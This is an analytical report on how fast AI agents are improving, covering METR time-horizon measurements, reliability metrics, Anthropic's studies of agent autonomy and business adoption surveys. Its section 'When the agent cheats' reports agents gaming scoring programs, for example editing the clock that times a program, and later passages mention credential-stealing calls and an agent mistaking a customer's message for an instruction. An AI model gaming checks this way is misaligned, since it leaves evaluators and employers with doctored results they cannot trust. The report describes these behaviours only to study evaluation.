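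Agents now recover from errors well enough to do some very long tasks. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, criticised the experiment because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, Google's software could kill and restart stuck agents, and the company released neither the code nor the logs. Yet they counted it as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. Kapoor and Narayanan are the leading advocates of a slow shift, so their assessment counts heavily against the simple version of the compounding-error argument. It does not establish how often agents succeed, or on which tasks.

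### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, gave a more practical account of the same difficulty in an October 2025 interview, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. He counts reliability in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He says each nine takes as much work as the one before, and that his team at Tesla got through two or three in about five years.

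This forecast isn't clearly one of slow progress, because errors compound over the steps of a task. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it can complete about 690, so each extra nine of reliability makes the feasible task ten times longer. Gaining two or three nines in five years would double the length of feasible tasks every six to nine months, which is close to the seven-month doubling time that Anthropic gives for earlier years. The comparison is rough, because a nine in driving isn't the same unit as a nine per step of an agent's work. Still, it suggests that Karpathy and the people who draw exponential curves may be describing similar progress, and that they really disagree about how many nines a useful agent needs.

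Karpathy's later work shows how much this depends on the task. In March 2026 he released AutoResearch, which the blogger jacobbrooke95 (2026) describes as a 630-line program for automated experiments. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model has improved and starts again. Karpathy described the goal as research progress "without any human involvement". He can still expect agents in general to take a decade of work, because a five-minute test with a numerical score is about as easy to automate as research gets. In the most modest form of self-improvement, a model proposes many small changes and software keeps those that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated search for better training settings.

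### Reliability as a separate measurement

Average scores can mislead if what matters is very high reliability, such as 99.9%. Most agent tests give the same 70% score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100 and to one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A business can give the first agent those 70 tasks and keep the others, but it can't rely on the second agent for any of them.

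In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such agents. They ran each task several times and scored the consistency of the outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. By this measure, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16. They also measured whether an agent still succeeded when conditions changed, such as when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and whether its stated confidence matched its results. They kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disastrous failures.

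Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Narayanan estimates that reliability improved by five or ten percentage points over about two years. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks, and running without supervision.

The finding is important, but the formula for outcome consistency makes progress look slower in one respect. It counts dependable failure as consistent, so if an agent's chance of success at every task improves from 30% to 60%, its score falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Some of the apparent stagnation may come from agents that used to fail every time and now succeed sometimes. A manager would still have good reason to hesitate before leaving such an agent alone. The results also don't cover models released since Narayanan's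 talk in July.

### Doubts about the models and about the pace

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that larger language models will overcome this unreliability. He has argued since well before ChatGPT that neural networks handle unfamiliar situations poorly and need to be combined with software that reasons by explicit rules. At the start of 2025 he predicted that companies would promote agents all year but that agents would be reliable only in narrow uses, if at all. Newport argues in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that nearly all the breakthroughs that followed were in computer code and mathematics, where language is highly structured and specialised training data are plentiful.

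The best reply is that code is a narrow subject with wide uses, because much office work consists of moving and checking information that a program can handle. Coding agents also rely on conventional software to run and test what the model writes. Marcus can fairly say that this resembles the combination he asked for, though his opponents can answer that it was achieved without the new kind of AI he thought necessary.

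Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His remark is somewhat credible because Meta is spending heavily on AI and has little to gain from lowering expectations. But he had expected a lot, saying in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI within the year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. Agents could have advanced more slowly than that and still produced the rapid growth in their work that OpenAI and Anthropic have recorded since.

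### Which predictions have held up

Sceptical forecasts have been least accurate about programming. In 2025 the Knight Institute essay described AI's effect on real-world software engineering as apparently modest, and a year later Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, were explaining why adoption had been exceptionally rapid. The claim that compounding errors rule out long tasks has also proved wrong, at least where an agent can test its own work. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That claim is harder to defend now that METR has credited AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration, though nobody has shown an AI system that builds its successors without people.

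Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that better coding agents would not bring mass layoffs of programmers has held so far. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers in the United States was still growing, although about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Their August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", is based on two case studies. Karpathy's decade runs until 2035, and the claim that adaptation takes decades can't be settled much before then.

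One of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction is hard to score because they discount experiments in which people give a small sum to charity, which people often do willingly. Evidence that AI is a better fundraiser than a person would count against the spirit of the prediction without clearly refuting it.

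The greatest risk to Narayanan and Kapoor's position is the feedback loop in AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, predicted that each leading laboratory would have the equivalent of tens of thousands of workers within a year or two, and then hundreds of thousands. By August, Anthropic was already running tens of thousands of agents at once. Narayanan replies that however many agents a laboratory runs, the obstacles outside it remain. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. But in a footnote to their reply to critics, he and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

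## Whether agents can complete long tasks alone

The claim that agents can do ever longer tasks rests mainly on one series of measurements, which METR has published since early 2025. METR times skilled people on a task and then checks whether an agent can do the same task without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR claims much less than people who share the resulting chart often do. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, they often mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

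### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, currently 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take 16 hours or more. Each task's instructions contain everything a worker needs, and a program can score the result. A long task has to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a company can't lengthen its agents' time horizon by running more copies.

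METR then pays people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow worker. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

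Next, METR connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks and runs the agent six times on each test task. Software and human reviewers then check the runs for cheating. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but their speed doesn't affect the score.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of human time:

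P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length always changes the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

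### What a horizon of nearly five hours means

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the original collection of tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% time horizon at 27 minutes. These two estimates determine b. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so b × (log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two base-2 logarithms is 3.42, so b is about 0.41. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, log₂ 289 − log₂ 480 is −0.73, and the formula gives a 43% chance of success.

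This curve is very shallow, so doubling the length of a task reduces the model's odds of success by only about a third. The same formula predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete one in three 16-hour tasks but fail about one in thirty tasks that take a person one minute. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can be left alone for any job shorter than five hours.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model of METR's early results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

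P = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, so the predicted success rate halves each time a task gets longer by that amount. This is the sceptics' calculation of compounding errors, applied to minutes instead of steps. For Opus 4.5, whose 50% time horizon is 289 minutes, the model predicts an 80% time horizon of 93 minutes (0.32 × 289), more than three times METR's figure. It predicts a 10% success rate at 16 hours, while METR's curve gives 33%.

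Opus 4.5 was thus worse at short tasks and better at long ones than a constant failure rate would imply. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. If it nearly always completes some of them and nearly always fails others, length alone predicts success poorly, and the curve of success against length flattens. METR reports this pattern for GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that gets through the early part of a long task may also have understood the problem and so be less likely to fail later. In either case, the accumulation of small errors explains only part of why agents fail.

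The two models disagree most about very high reliability. Ord's formula would give Opus 4.5 a 99% time horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve would give it about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But for a business that needs 99% or 99.9% reliability, the length of the horizon matters as much as its growth rate, and METR's data leave that length very uncertain.

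### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The values below run from GPT-4 to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Those up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, so Opus 4.5 has a slightly longer horizon here than in the worked example.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
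| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

METR has had to revise its horizon estimates more than once. For the January version, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Switching to different testing software had smaller and less regular effects. On the same tasks, the switch lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the results of recent models by up to a fifth, and Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

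These corrections are small compared with the growth from minutes to hours, but they affect the estimated speed of that growth. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled every 196 days, or about seven months. For models released since 2023, the January revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 days to 89. Anthropic's figure of about four months is close to the 131-day estimate. People who quote seven months, four months or 89 days are therefore using much the same data with different starting dates.

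Measuring growth from an early date includes years of slower growth, but measuring from a later one may overstate how much the models improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth that followed probably owes more to how the scale works than to better models.

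Progress on easier tasks can't explain all of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past those tasks in February 2025, with a time horizon of one hour, and nine months later Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes, a doubling about every 3.7 months. Two models are limited evidence, particularly when METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about 3 to 12 hours, but they suggest that a doubling time near four months holds for harder tasks too.

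The human times are another source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, so if half the people who try a task give up, the recorded time doesn't reflect their difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

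ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the times it recorded for those tasks are shorter than a typical worker's would be. Recent models would then have longer time horizons than METR reports, and those horizons would have grown faster. METR would have to release more data about its contractors to settle the question.

### How soon agents might do a month's work

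A working month is about 167 hours. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach a month. At one doubling every 89 days, that would take ten months, until January 2027. If each doubling takes four months, the date is about May 2027, and if each takes seven months, it is March 2028.

METR has little confidence in the number used to start this calculation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR had human timings for 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Before testing Mythos Preview, METR called the task collection "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next table shows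 the calculation repeated from both ends of the interval.

| Doubling time | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 13 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | 17 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 30 months | 24 months | 11 months |

The earliest of these dates was August 2026 and the latest is September 2028. Uncertainty about where Mythos Preview stood matters about as much as the dispute over the growth rate. Better tests could reduce that uncertainty without new models.

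All nine dates are for a 50% chance of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads an 80% time horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview from METR's chart. Starting from that figure, the same three growth rates give an 80% time horizon of a month's work between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2029.

Extrapolation also assumes that the growth will continue. METR fits an exponential curve because it describes the data much better than a straight line and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. It has also considered an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. METR argues that the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend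 on the same kind of extrapolation.

### When the agent cheats

Longer tasks would not solve every measurement problem. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but, Metavert reports, could not produce a robust figure. It got three values, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

Cheating here means satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might edit the clock that times it. If the evaluator counts the run as a success, the model gets credit for useless work. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have completed the task honestly without the shortcut. The evaluator can also discard the run, but that leaves the tasks that are hard to cheat on, which may not resemble the rest.

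Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do useful work unattended should count cheating as failure, since an employer who receives a doctored result is no better off. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried would also want the higher time horizon, measured without counting cheating as failure. The two figures can differ widely for an agent that cheats often.

### Work that a program can't score

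Even honest success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's contractors also started each task without background knowledge. An employee who knows the project would usually be faster, so a task that METR lists as two hours may take that employee much less time.

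METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends across domains but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Agents could therefore be improving quickly at nearly everything and still become useful for different jobs years apart.

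*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the tests now rely less on work that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

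In one of the new tasks, models graded philosophical arguments and did less well than people. In another, they designed an evaluation of AI systems, which is METR's own specialty. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That is real progress, although the bar must be lower than usefulness. But it has no natural unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time for it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

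The conclusion about evaluation design is directly relevant to the feedback loop in AI research. It agrees with Anthropic's finding that models were good at correcting researchers' detours but seldom improved on their better decisions.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has the best published data on real work, because its figures come from tasks its researchers wanted done. In November 2026 it estimated how often agents completed such tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

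If the two groups stand for tasks of three and six hours, applying METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% time horizon on OpenAI's work of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. The 80% time horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. Agents became much more likely to complete a long task but only a little more dependable on short ones, which helps explain why people read the figures so differently. Both estimates rest on two points per month, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in those groups, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact minutes.

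Naam emphasises the second result. He estimates the 80% time horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening and that the well-known charts are "badly misleading" about both present abilities and future growth.

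He is right that the charts provide little evidence about what a company can safely delegate. His argument about growth is weaker, because it depends on the choice of 80%. At 50%, OpenAI's agents have improved at close to the rate the charts suggest. His comparison also converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons. For the newest models, this produces horizons of several hours, which nobody has measured directly.

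Familiarity with the work probably explains much of the remaining gap. Naam notes that an expert in a field may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, a six-hour task there could take one of METR's contractors 30 hours or more. If success falls with task length as it does for Mythos Preview, whose horizons are 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%, a five- or sixfold difference would be enough to produce OpenAI's October success rates. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably more capable than a model that METR tested in March. If so, familiarity doesn't explain the whole gap, and the messiness of real work also lowers their success.

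### Freelance projects

Results have been much worse outside software. In October 2025 Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Professionals had already completed each project, in a median of 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared each agent's files with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

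GPT-5, released two months before, had a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's tasks. If its success rate fell as gradually with task length as that of Opus 4.5, it should complete roughly a third of tasks that take 11.5 hours. The difference between one in three and one in forty is too large for familiarity to explain, since freelancers also start out knowing little about a client. Many of the projects require an agent to work with drawings, sound or three-dimensional models and to notice when the result looks wrong, which METR's tasks hardly test. The 2.5% result is now more than a year old and predates every model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so it is better evidence of how much agents' abilities vary between kinds of work than of what they can do today.

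## How widely agents are used and how much freedom they are given

Tests such as METR's measure what an agent can do when nobody interrupts it. Detailed evidence on how much freedom people allow agents in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which reports a significant "deployment overhang". The study used whole sessions from Claude Code, which showed how long the agent ran, when it stopped and who stopped it. It also used data from the public API, through which other businesses build products on Claude. This data was far more varied, but the researchers could see only separate tool calls, of which they took a random sample of 998,481.

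For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read customers' records. A Claude model read them instead and rated how risky each call was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a person seemed to be supervising. Many of the results are therefore a model's ratings of its own maker's products, although the researchers could measure the length of Claude Code's turns directly.

### Short turns and a few very long ones

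A turn begins when Claude Code starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of turns, and people back from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

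The same growth makes the steady median hard to interpret. If new users give agents small tasks while established users give them larger ones, the median can stay flat even though each person lets the agent run longer than before.

### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which suggests that experience does not simply make users more trusting.

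Both changes follow from a different way of supervising. A new user can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approval, she can stop a command only by interrupting. On Feng and colleagues' scale, she has moved from approver towards observer.

Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. Roughly a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

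Experience may not explain the whole difference either. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and may also give it harder work that needs more correction.

The API data also showed less supervision of difficult tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between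 approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

### How risky the work is

Across the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample alone.

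The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it can mistake a customer's message that an agent is sorting for an instruction from someone in charge.

Most of the work was mundane. Agents making restaurant reservations had little autonomy because they were following explicit instructions. Agents that sorted customer-service requests or entered data-science competitions acted more independently. The riskiest groups of calls included attempts to steal login credentials. Anthropic believes many of these were security tests, but it can't tell from a single call whether the action was real.

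Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, and no other field exceeded a few percentage points. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this, because half the calls came from outside software engineering. The sampling favours programming, because an agent that edits a file fifty times contributes fifty calls, while one that settles a customer's complaint may contribute two. Anthropic's customers may also include more programmers than its competitors' do.

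### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic bases its claim that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise on two observations. First, the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when a new model appeared, which suggests that users were gradually making use of abilities the models already had. Second, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

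Neither observation shows whether autonomy rose because users changed their habits or because models improved. The length of the longest turns would also rise smoothly if each new model could do more and users took weeks to discover it. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during the period the staff data covers, so a more capable model could explain both the higher success rate and the fewer interventions, in which case autonomy would only have kept pace with ability.

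The comparison with METR's tests is weaker still. Anthropic compares METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours of human work, with a 99.9th-percentile turn length of about 42 minutes, but cautions that the units differ. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in about 42 minutes, so there may be no gap between the longest turns and the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes of human work, which the same agent would finish in about four minutes. By that standard, some users were already giving Claude more freedom than it could use dependably.

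The very short median turn doesn't prove that people withhold freedom from agents, because a turn may be short simply because the user asked for a one-line change. Gaps in the data could also make the overhang look smaller or larger than it is. Customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, in which case agents have less autonomy than they seem to and the overhang is larger. Claude may also have identified supervision that didn't happen, which would mean that agents have more autonomy and the overhang is smaller. Agents built on other companies' models could differ in either direction.

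An overhang probably exists for some programming tasks, since a product that asks permission for every action by default must hold back users who don't need those requests. Its size is unknown.

### Who makes the decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures freedom by who makes the decisions, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and credit each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan.

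Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average. The number was around 8 when the user kept control of execution and 16 when Claude did most of the planning. It also rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from 5 for a novice's typical instruction to 12 for an expert's. "Expert" here means someone who knows the problem, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as one if she knows exactly which rules her script must apply.

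Experts also got better results. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or above. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

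These results suggest that some of the supervision is useful. An expert who gives a precise instruction gets more done without stepping in, while a novice who lets the agent run may not recognise a bad result. But Anthropic's classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected Claude, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from sessions that were going well for other reasons.

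Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic estimates from freelance job postings that the average task became 27% more valuable, but it can't see whether anyone used the results. The study also excludes use in which no person exchanges messages with the agent, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Agents probably have the most freedom in that kind of use, so the finding that people do most of the planning applies only to more supervised use.

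### How many businesses use AI

No official data series counts AI agents. The closest is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau has changed the question twice.

| Question asks about | Period | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
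| AI in producing goods or services | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| AI in any business function | Mid-November 2025 | 17.3% |
| AI in any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | Early November 2026 | 25.0% |

The older figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the newer ones from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The jump in November 2025 came from a change in the question's wording. The old question missed firms that used AI only in areas such as marketing or accounting, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). In a similar European survey, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

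Willison (2026) traces the latest survey wording to an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence in federal documents (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of businesses answering "do not know" when asked whether they use AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in one survey, while the share answering yes hardly changed. The timing suggests that the new name caused the increase, but nobody has established this.

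The survey's figures are comparable from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026. Over those 46 weeks, the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points, or about eight points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. The growth has also been close to what firms predicted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on a supplement to the survey, reports that around the turn of the year firms expected use to reach 22% within six months, and by late June it was 21.7%.

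The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because most firms are tiny. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, but those firms employed 32% of workers. By early October 2026, about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Use was often limited to a few functions, with 57% of adopters using AI in three or fewer.

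All these figures include any firm where someone used a chatbot for a business purpose even once in two weeks, so they are better read as a rough upper limit on agent use than as a measure of it.

### Agents in business and the missing profits

The best recent source on agents is a survey of 1,719 people at companies around the world, carried out by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Agents are less deeply used than these percentages might suggest, since no more than about 12% of respondents reported scaling them in any single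 function.

Smaller firms often use AI without using agents. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey in which, among small-business owners who used AI, 86% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT but only 18% used agents. The respondents weren't typical owners, since all 2,473 had graduated from a Goldman Sachs training programme, according to the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Even so, about three quarters of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it.

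In McKinsey's surveys, about 37% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026 attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, yet 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. The 37% figure counts any effect on earnings, so it would not change if organisations that already profited from AI began to profit more. But the share who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant also stayed flat, at about 6%.

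*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Usage averaged an hour and a half a week, so even the executives who used AI regularly may not have used it much. Most of the three-year period came before dependable agents existed, so the result is stronger evidence about chatbots than about agents.

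### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

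The company's output had nearly doubled by the tenth month. Little changed on the day of the announcement. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, to separate AI's effect from other changes at the firm. Under the strictest controls, the gain at the observed levels of use was 1.5 times. The exact effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

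The slow build-up supports Anthropic's view that people take time to start using what models can already do. The researchers could not separate the effects of three successive generations of Claude, because the records didn't show which model each developer was using. But the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5, so better models probably mattered too.

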